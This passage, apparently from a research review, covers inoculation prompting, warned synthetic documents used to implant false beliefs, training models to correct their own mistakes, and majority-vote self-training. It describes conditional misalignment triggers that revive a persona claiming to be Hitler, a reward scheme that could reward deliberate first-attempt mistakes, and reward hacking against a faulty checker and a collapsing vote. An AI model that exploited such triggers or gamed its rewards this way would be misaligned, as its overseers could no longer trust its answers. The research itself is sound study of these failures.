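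The two lines of research also differ in where the label appears and in the kind of text used. An inoculation prompt is an instruction in a conversation, and the model learns the reply to it. Replies ought to depend on instructions, so a model that speaks Spanish only when asked is behaving normally. In a synthetic document, the warning and the story are parts of one text. The story reads as a description of the world, and whether Sheeran won a race shouldn't depend on what is written at the top of the page.

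Slocum and colleagues came close to testing these differences. They compared warnings with instructions to pretend that the false claims were true, using both documents and chats. In the chats, they put the instruction to pretend in a system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, and removed it before testing the model.

| Label | In documents | In chats |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the content is false | Less belief in egregious claims only | Less belief in egregious claims only |
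| An instruction to pretend that it is true | Less belief, and none in egregious claims | No belief in any of the claims |

Combining the chat format with the instruction to pretend prevented belief in every claim, but neither was enough alone. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction lets the model treat the replies as role-play, so that training changes how it plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The longer warning in their documents also summarised the false story, which should have made the story predictable, but it did not protect the model. This suggests that predictability is not enough and that what the model is told to do also matters.

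### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model has usually still learned the bad behaviour and may show it when a prompt resembles the one from training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The model behaved well on ordinary test questions almost every time, but when the same questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same training had almost no such effect on GPT-4o.

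In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its replies when the test question used the answer format from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of them claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of replies when that instruction was absent. When it was restored, the rate was close to 100%, much higher than without inoculation.

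Even the instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behaviour back at substantial rates, although its opposite meaning should have made the behaviour less likely. Here too, the word "never" had less influence than the rest of the sentence. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt had far fewer accidental triggers.

Other researchers have found similar triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned to connect bad behaviour with an invented token. Even a negated version of the prompt containing the token often brought out the behaviour. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt is more likely to act as a trigger if it produces internal activity in the model similar to that during the inoculated training. This similarity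 predicted the triggers better than similarity in the prompts' wording did.

On-policy data can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. Given the exact training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions after training on its own false answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. With on-policy data, prompts that were only similar or opposite in meaning to the training prompt no longer had any effect. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that inoculation only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

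A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts may therefore report that the error is corrected when the model still makes it in a narrower set of situations. Narrowing the error can still be worthwhile if people rarely create those situations. Wichers and colleagues found a related problem in two of the six models they tested, which became more likely to misbehave when a user explicitly asked them to.

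### How far the results apply

The warned documents in these experiments were synthetic, which may make them easier to learn from than real text. They repeated one claim thousands of times, and no other training document contradicted it. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency and direct repetition strengthened belief much more than realism did. A single warned article on a real website should therefore have a far smaller effect than 10,000 warned documents, regardless of how the warning affects the model.

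Another objection is that low-rank fine-tuning might be able to store a simple belief but not the more complicated lesson that the belief is false. This method uses less compute than full training because it leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Slocum and colleagues showed that even an extremely small update can implant a false belief if training lasts long enough, but that doesn't answer the objection. Answering it would require comparing low-rank and full training on the same documents with warnings attached.

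Pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, may also differ, because a model that sees many sources could learn which ones to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions that linked invented names to famous people. One random string marked definitions that agreed with the other training data, and another marked definitions that contradicted it. When the model was then trained on new definitions, it learned more from those marked with the first string.

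This suggests that a label can work if earlier examples have taught the model what it implies. But the effect was small, and in one test the model learned even more from definitions with a completely new mark, which the researchers could not explain. Slocum and colleagues found that attributing false documents to more or less credible people and institutions had no strong effect.

Retracted scientific articles are a rough real-world comparison, since journals label them as unreliable after publication. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models about 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82–88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. But nobody knows how often their training data included the retraction notices, so the labels may have been missing from it.

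Measuring belief by asking questions has limits too. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents, then tested their factual answers and their choices in a game that depended on those facts. The models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time, but their false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on true documents. A belief rate of 88.6% therefore doesn't mean that a model will act on the claim 88.6% of the time. Correct answers don't guarantee correct decisions either, because later training on the truth restored the factual answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

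Penman repeated part of the main experiment on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, using two of the six claims from Mayne and colleagues. The model identified the Sheeran story as fictional in 22% of its answers, whether or not its training included warnings. For the other claim, the rate was 0% with warnings and 30% without. An answer can express doubt without calling a story fictional, so this measure isn't quite the reverse of belief. But the results support the original finding that warnings give little or no protection. Penman also used low-rank fine-tuning and synthetic documents, so the replication doesn't settle the objections to those methods.

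The same paper introduces a way to label a document as fictional through the training update instead of the text. Penman trained a set of small networks, called Goggles, to alter the gradient while the model learns from a document, which pushes the model towards the answers it would give if it knew the document was fictional. The model then identified the two claims as fictional in 94% and 76% of its answers, even though the documents contained no warnings. Building the networks took about 190 hours of computing on advanced chips, but a developer can reuse them on new documents with the same model.

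A more direct method trained the model on the documents and, at the same time, on answers from a copy of the model that had been told the documents were fictional. This did about as well on the Sheeran claim, with 95%, and much better on the other, with 100%. It requires new questions and answers for every claim, but it gives the model practice in answering questions about the claim correctly, which a warning does not.

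## Training models to notice and fix their own mistakes

A warning marks an error but gives the model no practice in fixing it. Developers can provide that practice with worked solutions that include a mistake, identify it in the next line, and then give the correct step. Models trained with reinforcement learning often revise their reasoning like this without being shown how, but such training is expensive. Wu and colleagues, whose multiplication example illustrated loss masking earlier, tested whether supervised fine-tuning could produce the same behaviour.

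The idea came from self-driving cars. One team had trained a driving program only on good driving, and on a real road the car drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. The program had never seen how to recover, so the team randomly shifted the camera's view during training and taught the program to steer back.

### Inserted mistakes in multiplication and Sudoku

Wu and colleagues trained three small models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They trained one copy of each model only on correct solutions. For the other copy, they inserted one to four mistakes into a fifth of the solutions, masked each mistake from the loss, and followed it with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

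For multiplication, the researchers based the inserted mistakes on ones that fine-tuned models had made, using six kinds of error, such as a wrong carry or a changed digit. They then collected 100 real mistakes from each model and generated 10,000 artificial ones for each step where a real one had occurred. Between 95% and 99% of the real mistakes appeared among the artificial ones. They did not report this check for Sudoku.

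Training on mistakes improved accuracy only slightly. The gains were under 5% in multiplication. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 improved by about 10%, while Gemma 3 did not improve.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first mistake and let the models continue. They checked whether the models flagged the mistake in the next line and whether they corrected it in the line after that. Some of the mistakes were inserted. Others came from the copy of the model trained only on correct solutions, so they were similar but not identical to the tested model's own mistakes.

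| Model and task | Measure | Inserted mistakes | Model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

### Announcing a mistake and then repeating it

Recognising a mistake often did not lead to fixing it. Qwen2.5 flagged 78% of its own multiplication mistakes but corrected only 40%. In almost four cases out of ten, it wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then another wrong step, sometimes the same one. In the running example, the model would write "17 × 4 = 58", then "Ah! I made a mistake", then "17 × 4 = 58" again.

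It is unclear how often models repeated a mistake after recognising it. In their results, Wu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 repeated the original mistake in 25% of the cases it failed to correct, or 15 of every 100 mistakes. It announced 38 of every 100 mistakes without correcting them, so it repeated at most two-fifths of those. In their discussion, however, they write that models almost always repeated mistakes they recognised but did not correct. The lower figure seems safer because it is based on a specific test.

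The model can't have learned this repetition directly from the training data, where the line after an admission was always correct. Wu and colleagues think the model still gave the original wrong step the highest probability. That counts as entrenchment, but the exposure probably didn't cause it, since overall accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on responses that began with off-topic text, followed by an admission such as "Wait, that's not right" and then an answer to the question. They masked the off-topic part and varied the share of these examples from 10% to 90%. During testing, they altered the model's internal activations to push it off topic.

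Models trained on more of these examples made second attempts more often, but those attempts were no more likely to improve on the first. The models may have learned only the outward form of a correction. However, the interference continued during the second attempt, which may have limited its quality. McKenzie and colleagues also tried only one training recipe.

### Why the practice did not carry over

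Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. To test this, they added Sudoku, where checking a move only means looking for a broken rule. Two of the three models gained more in Sudoku than in multiplication, so the difficulty of checking may matter. But Qwen2.5 recognised only 8% of its own Sudoku mistakes, so easy checking was not enough to make every model notice its errors.

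Making the models' choice of words more random, which might have helped them find a different step, hardly changed correction rates in multiplication. Doubling the weight of the admission and the correction in the loss made no real difference to Qwen2.5 either.

They favour the explanation that the inserted mistakes don't match the model's own. The large drops in the table support this. The wrong numbers themselves were mostly the same, but they occur in different places. An inserted "17 × 4 = 58" appears at a random step, which the model could usually have done correctly, so it can redo the step, get 68 and notice the conflict. If the model wrote 58 itself, it will tend to get 58 again, so it sees no conflict and has no better answer to substitute. That would account for both the missed mistakes and the repeated ones, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

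Another untested suggestion is that the model develops separate mechanisms for calculating a step and checking it, and never learns to use the check to change the calculation. Wu and colleagues also argue that their result helps explain the success of reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own mistakes. But they didn't train a model on its own mistakes, so evidence for this explanation has to come from other studies.

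Models can also correct a mistake in someone else's text but miss the same mistake in their own answer, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes as a "blind spot". According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the average blind-spot rate was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding a word such as "But" after the mistake often prompted a correction, so these models could fix mistakes but rarely did so on their own. The blind spot can't explain the gap Wu and colleagues found, because both kinds of mistake appeared in the model's own solution.

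### SCoRe and the failure of supervised corrections

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already found that supervised training on corrections works poorly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they had Gemini 1.5 Flash make two attempts at mathematics problems from the MATH collection, holding out 500 of the problems for testing. When they asked for the second attempt, they told the model that there might be an error but not whether there was one.

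"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" tests two supervised methods that use the model's own answers. One fine-tunes the model only on revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other pairs wrong answers with separately produced right ones. The table compares both with SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method the paper introduces.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
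|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong–right and right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

(The last two columns are percentages of all problems.)

Training on pairs of first and second answers mainly taught the model to keep its first answer. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes, the second attempt no longer corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones. They call this "behaviour collapse".

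The other problem was distribution shift. As training on pairs continued, the model got better at correcting stored wrong answers from an earlier version of itself but worse at correcting the ones it now produced. Similarly, in a programming test, training on pairs helped Gemini 1.0 Pro repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but its second attempts at its own programs were slightly less accurate than its first.

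Training on the model's current mistakes solves the distribution shift but doesn't prevent the collapse. Kumar and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. A model can score equally well in training by improving its answer on the second attempt or by getting it right the first time and repeating it. Only learning to improve its answer helps when it gets a new problem wrong.

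SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from the original model's. This preserves ordinary mistakes for the model to practise correcting and makes the two attempts less alike. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement, equal to the change in score between attempts multiplied by a constant.

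If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the constant is 2, a second attempt that fixes a wrong answer scores 3, one that keeps a right answer scores 1, and one that changes a right answer to a wrong one scores −2. In principle, this scoring could teach the model to make mistakes on purpose on its first attempt, because a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3 in total and two right answers score 2. There was no sign of this in the MATH results, where first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

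SCoRe was the first method of its kind to produce a clear gain from the second attempt, but in mathematics it did so mostly by making the model less likely to replace right answers with wrong ones. Training improved the change in accuracy between attempts by 15.6 percentage points, of which 14.4 came from keeping more right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. About 85% of the wrong first answers were still wrong after the second attempt. The programming results are better evidence that the method helps a model fix its mistakes. On the HumanEval test, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, and the model fixed 15.2% of the problems, up from 7.9% before training.

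### Pretraining on mistakes and immediate corrections

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that supervised training on mistakes can work well if it starts in pretraining. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems. The most common mistake in these problems is to start calculating a quantity before the quantities it depends on are known. The researchers inserted such premature steps, each followed immediately by a marker cancelling it and then by the correct step.

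Accuracy on one set of hard problems rose from 78% to 94% when the training solutions had a 50% chance of an inserted mistake at each step. The model trained on the same amount of text in both cases, so it saw fewer problems when the solutions contained mistakes.

Masking the mistakes was unnecessary. With a 20% chance of a mistake at each step, the trained models cancelled fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, so they had not picked up the habit of making mistakes. At each point in the training text, a correct step was still much more likely than a mistake, and the mistakes were spread randomly over many wrong quantities, so no single mistake could become the most likely step. The warned documents about Ed Sheeran, by contrast, repeated one false claim thousands of times.

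Even fake mistakes helped if there were not too many. Because real mistakes with corrections are hard to collect, Ye and colleagues also created fake ones by copying a later step of the solution to an earlier point and cancelling it there. Some of the copied steps were valid there. With a 10% chance of a fake mistake, average accuracy across all tests rose from 91.8% to 95.5%. With a 50% chance, it fell to 74.6%. Genuine mistakes at that same rate raised it to 97.5%.

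Adding the mistakes after pretraining was much less effective. Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on correct solutions and applied low-rank fine-tuning on solutions with genuine mistakes. Average accuracy reached 92.9% at best, hardly above the original 91.8%. With the smallest updates it fell to 85.2%, but only to 90.5% when they masked the mistakes, so exposure to the errors caused most of the drop. Updating all the parameters raised accuracy to 96.9%, but this took as much training as pretraining on the mistakes would have.

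These models also recognised mistakes more easily than they corrected them. With a small amount of extra training, a model pretrained only on correct solutions could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But just after making a mistake, it detected the problem only about 60% of the time. Having it go back and retry whenever it detected a mistake raised accuracy on one set of hard problems only from 78% to 80%.

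### Why the results differ

Two differences help reconcile Ye and colleagues' success with Wu and colleagues' failure. Ye and colleagues included mistakes throughout pretraining, while Wu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models. The mistakes also differed in how hard they were to fix. A model that cancels a premature step only has to choose a different quantity, because it has not yet calculated anything wrong, whereas one that has written "17 × 4 = 58" must redo the calculation it just failed.

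The two papers also measured different things. Ye and colleagues mainly report final accuracy, and some of their gain may come from models learning to avoid premature steps rather than recover from them. Inserting arithmetic mistakes throughout pretraining and then testing error recognition and correction separately would help show which difference matters most.

Later work suggests that longer training can help models that are already pretrained. *RetrySQL* (2025) continued pretraining existing programming models on database queries that included mistakes and corrections. It reports gains of up to 4 percentage points overall and 9 on difficult queries, compared with the same training without mistakes.

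Other researchers have trained models on mistakes that arise during reasoning instead of artificial ones. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes about 6,000 training examples in which a formal logic program found a faulty step and the model went back to it. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), models had to find a path through a hidden network. A model trained only on successful paths rarely recovered from a wrong turn. Models trained on failed branches, together with the correct point to return to, found substantially more solutions. The method was less reliable on Sudoku and a block-stacking task, where results depended on the format of the examples and the weight given to failures.

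Behaviour collapse has remained a problem in reinforcement learning. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a paper on models that write code to reproduce charts, reports that ordinary training on both attempts led the model to repeat its first answer 46.9% of the time and improve only 3.4% of the charts. Training the model on its second attempt first, as SCoRe does, produced much stronger self-correction.

*Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (2026) describes a system that repairs code for web pages. When small fixes had stopped helping, the system trained on stored examples was about equally likely to try another small fix or a broader one. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts made it clearly favour the broader fix. Unlike a model checking its own arithmetic, this system could detect whether errors in the code had decreased.

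Reinforcement learning also works only if the model already has some ability to build on. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to three models that were weak at mathematical reasoning in Korean, then gave them wrong solutions to Korean mathematics problems. Depending on the model and the test, only 2–29% of the responses showed real self-correction.

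### A separate corrector

Developers can also train a separate corrector and leave the original model unchanged. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *BackPlay* for diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in several tokens at once. Tokens chosen at the same time may not fit together, and an early choice can turn out to be wrong once more of the text has been filled in.

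The corrector is a small network that estimates whether each token is right. It learns from the model's own early guesses, which the researchers place among correct tokens from later in the process. When the model is in use, the system blanks the tokens the corrector rates least likely to be right, and the model fills them in again. Because the model's parameters never change, training the corrector on errors can't entrench them in the model, but it can't improve the model's first guesses either.

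Liu and colleagues tested the method with LLaDA 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the results when the model filled in four tokens at a time.

| Method | Accuracy | Average passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.2% | 39.8 |
| Corrector trained on random wrong tokens | 58.4% | 40.5 |
| Redoing random tokens, no trained corrector | 63.1% | 58.7 |
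| Corrector trained on the model's own errors | 67.5% | 50.4 |

Training on the model's own errors worked much better than training on random ones, which agrees with SCoRe's results. But redoing randomly chosen tokens produced about seven of the eleven points gained, which means much of the benefit comes from letting the model try again when it can see more of the text. When the model filled in one token at a time, the full method raised accuracy only from 75.4% to 76.7% and needed about 50% more passes.

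In a smaller model, Liu and colleagues compared training a separate corrector with training the model and corrector together. Without correction, joint training lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 60.6%. With correction, accuracy was 62.6% for joint training and 63.5% for the separate corrector. These differences are too small to show that joint training is generally worse.

BackPlay can also get stuck on a mistake, with the corrector repeatedly flagging a token and the model filling in the same one again. Liu and colleagues prevent this loop by temporarily exempting recently redone tokens from correction. This saves computation, but the flagged token stays in the text unless the model replaces it later.

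## Training on labels and judgments the model gives itself

Most of the training described so far required someone to know the right answer, but nobody may know it for the hardest problems. Developers can then use pseudo-labels, which come from a vote among the model's own attempts or from its own judgment. The winner of such a vote is usually the answer the model was already most likely to give, so this training can entrench errors. But it has also made models better at mathematics, sometimes nearly as much as training on true answers.

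### How a vote becomes a reward

Majority-vote training repeats five steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, often between 8 and 64.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each attempt that agrees with the pseudo-label scores 1, and every other attempt scores 0.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as GRPO updates the model as if the pseudo-label came from an answer key.
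5. The updated model makes fresh attempts, which decide the next vote.

Some rewards can be correct even when the pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose a model makes two groups of ten attempts at 17 × 24. In group A, two attempts answer 398 and the other eight each give a different wrong answer. In group B, seven attempts answer 398 and three give the correct answer, 408.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
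| Winner of the vote | 398 | 398 |
| Rewards that are right | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Advantage of each 398 | +2.00 | +0.65 |
| Advantage of each other attempt | −0.50 | −1.53 |
| Update with a true answer key | None | The exact reverse |

The label is wrong in both groups, but in group A eight wrong attempts correctly score 0 and only the two 398s are wrongly rewarded. Weak models often produce groups like A. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that at the start of one majority-vote run, only 37% of the labels were right but 92% of the rewards were.

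That 92% overstates how safe the training is. With an answer key, ten wrong answers would all get the same score, and the group would have no effect on the model. The vote instead strongly reinforces each 398 in group A, so the model's scattered errors start to converge on one wrong answer. In group B, the vote reinforces the error and makes the right answer less likely. If all ten attempts agree, the advantages are all zero, and the model keeps its answer whether or not it is correct.

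### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, using its most common answer across 32 attempts at each problem as the label. On separate competition problems, the model at its best was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on correct answers.

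On the third set, about 17,000 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then fell. As accuracy collapsed, the model's reward suddenly rose. The model had stopped making many different errors and begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. An answer that never changes wins every vote, so the model earned full reward without solving anything.

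He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that better settings only postpone this outcome. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards derived from the model itself and varied the main settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. The reward based on votes failed more gradually than most of the others. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, and rewarding low entropy made the model repeat itself.

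He and colleagues start their mathematical explanation with a single problem. If a round of training ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. With β at 1, an answer of 398 that starts with a probability of 0.60 would rise to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 in three rounds, while an answer of 408 that starts at 0.20 would fall to about 0.02. Real updates move the probabilities in the same direction, but only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the winner's probability approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its probability.

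An experiment by He and colleagues fits this account. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Over 600 steps of majority-vote training, the model collapsed when the training set had 512 or more problems, but not when it had 32 or 128. He et al. then chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and usually led the vote by a clear margin. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, and the model gave nearly the same answer every time it tried a given problem. Training had entrenched its errors on those problems, yet its scores on two separate competition tests improved.

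One possible reason is that greater confidence helps on problems where the model already leans towards the right answer. In a related test, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the attempt with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems the model had corrected when it trained on them directly, because its most confident attempts at them were already mostly right. The test shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, but not that this usually helps.

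### Errors that cancel across problems

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a more general explanation of the early gains. Each training step combines updates from many problems and applies the total to shared parameters, which the argument about a single problem leaves out. They found that, in batches of 64 or 128 problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Updates from the rest of the batch can therefore outweigh the update from a wrong label.

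Whether training on a model's own wrong labels entrenches its errors depends on the directions in which those labels push its parameters. If 100 wrong labels each push by one unit in unrelated directions, the pushes mostly cancel and add up to about 10 units, compared with 100 if they all push the same way. Updates from correct answers partly share a direction, because habits such as careful working help with many problems. Once the batch is large, doubling it therefore nearly doubles the useful part of the update, while the total push from unrelated errors grows by only about 41%.

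Wilson and colleagues call errors that share a direction coherent. They split the vote's update into a part along the true update and a part at right angles to it, which they call misdirection. As the batch grows, misdirection relative to the true update approaches a floor:

floor = ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of problems with wrong labels, s_e is the typical size of the misdirecting error on one such problem, and s_g is the typical size of a true update. The average alignment between errors on different problems is ρ_e, and ρ_g is the same quantity for true updates. If the errors have no shared direction, ρ_e and the floor are both zero, however many labels are wrong. If 30% of the labels are wrong, and the errors are as large and as well aligned as the true updates, misdirection never falls below 0.3 times the size of the true update.

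To measure this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the gradient for every attempt by five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which let them work out the update any reward would have produced from the same attempts. They compared the updates' directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for the limited sample of problems, the cosine between the vote's update and the true one was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from votes were 30 to 60 times less aligned with each other than the true updates were.

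In the most persuasive test, Wilson and colleagues kept the number of errors roughly constant and changed only their pattern. They took true rewards for attempts by Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them. In one version, they chose which rewards to flip at random. In the other, they flipped the rewards for the longest correct attempts and the shortest wrong ones, so that every error favoured short answers.

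| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Sampling error can push these estimates slightly above 1.)

Random flips shrank the update but did not change its direction. When 30% of rewards were flipped based on length, the update differed slightly in direction from the true update. The update from a learned reward model, which gives higher scores to answers with certain general qualities, had a cosine of 0.98 with the true update. That is close to 1, but sampling error could not explain the difference.

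The main comparison leaves out groups like group A, in which every attempt is wrong, because they have no true update to compare with. When Wilson and colleagues put back all the groups they had left out for Qwen3-4B-Base, misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the true update. The corrected cosine stayed close to 1, which suggests that these groups add noise that a larger batch would average out, though it is still considerable in a batch of ordinary size.

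Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on hard problems outside the training set. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of these problems and right on the other 68. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many changes as repeated sampling alone would produce, and wrong on only 3 of the 68. The 13 changes from wrong to right are corrections by the definition used here, and they must have come from training on other problems.

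Training on true answers still did better than training on votes. On the full 500-problem test, single-attempt accuracy rose by 26.2 percentage points with true answers and 23.7 with votes. The accuracy of the most common answer rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true answers but only to 77.2% with votes. Training on votes mainly made the model give its most common answer more often, and was much less effective at correcting that answer when it was wrong.

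### Do cancelling errors explain the collapse?

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 problems each, or about 6,700 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems a step, and their model had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 when its accuracy peaked on DAPO. The models and settings differ, but Wilson and colleagues may have stopped at about the point where accuracy starts to fall. Their vote-trained model was already becoming much more random after step 15, a change they did not analyse.

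The errors showed an early sign that they can build up. Those from different training steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true updates. Over nine steps, their total grew a little faster than it would have if they were unrelated. Such a small effect might not matter in 26 steps but could matter in 1,000.

The final state of a collapsed model also fits the theory, because a model that gives the same answer to every question makes the most coherent error possible. But the theory doesn't explain how scattered errors turn into a shared one. Researchers could investigate that by measuring how closely the errors align throughout a run that ends in collapse.

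Another experiment provides more direct evidence that wrong labels cause collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on votes. The models collapsed, but they remained stable when the researchers repeated the training without the wrong votes. With the wrong votes included, the share of correct votes fell steadily before accuracy dropped. Wrong labels may therefore cancel out in the first steps but still cause a collapse later, because each round of errors affects the next vote.

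The results from small training sets are harder to reconcile with the theory. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when a model returns to the same problems until its errors accumulate. But the model trained by He and colleagues returned to the same 32 problems for 600 steps, with almost every label wrong, and did not collapse. This may be because once all the attempts at a problem give the same answer, the advantages are zero and the updates stop. Training on a small set can reach that state before the damage spreads, while a large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's attempts still differ.

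The choice of models weakens all of this evidence. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a common mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model could complete many of the test's questions from their opening words, so it had probably seen them before. An early gain in a Qwen model therefore doesn't show that the votes taught it anything. The gradient measurements are less open to this objection because they include two Llama models and compare gradient directions rather than test scores.

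### Falsehoods that follow a rule

Suppose a model has learned to carry one less than it should whenever it multiplies. It will compute 17 × 4 as 58 and make similar mistakes in thousands of other problems. The wrong votes will all support the same faulty rule. According to Wilson and colleagues, no batch is large enough to cancel errors like these.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) studied whether ordinary training on text filters out such rules. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other they followed one false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all the possible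 wrong ones. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

A model with 86 million parameters had a modest preference for the correct solution when the errors were random (59.0%), but none when they followed a consistent false rule (48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long). The results were similar in models with up to 3 billion parameters. However, the model did favour the truth over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

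Krestnikov also withdraws claims from the paper's first version. He had argued that models increasingly prefer the truth as the false rules become more complicated. The original measure compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer, so it rose whenever the model spread its probability over more wrong answers. The effect disappeared when Krestnikov counted all the wrong answers together.

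These models were trained to imitate text, so the experiments don't directly test majority-vote training. But they make it more plausible that the theory's bad case occurs in practice. If a misconception is consistent and common in a model's original training text, the model may learn it as a rule, and its votes would then repeat the misconception across many problems.

Reinforcement learning experiments with deliberately faulty checkers support the same distinction. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker. In another experiment, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions at random lowered a model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped at random.

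### A model as its own judge

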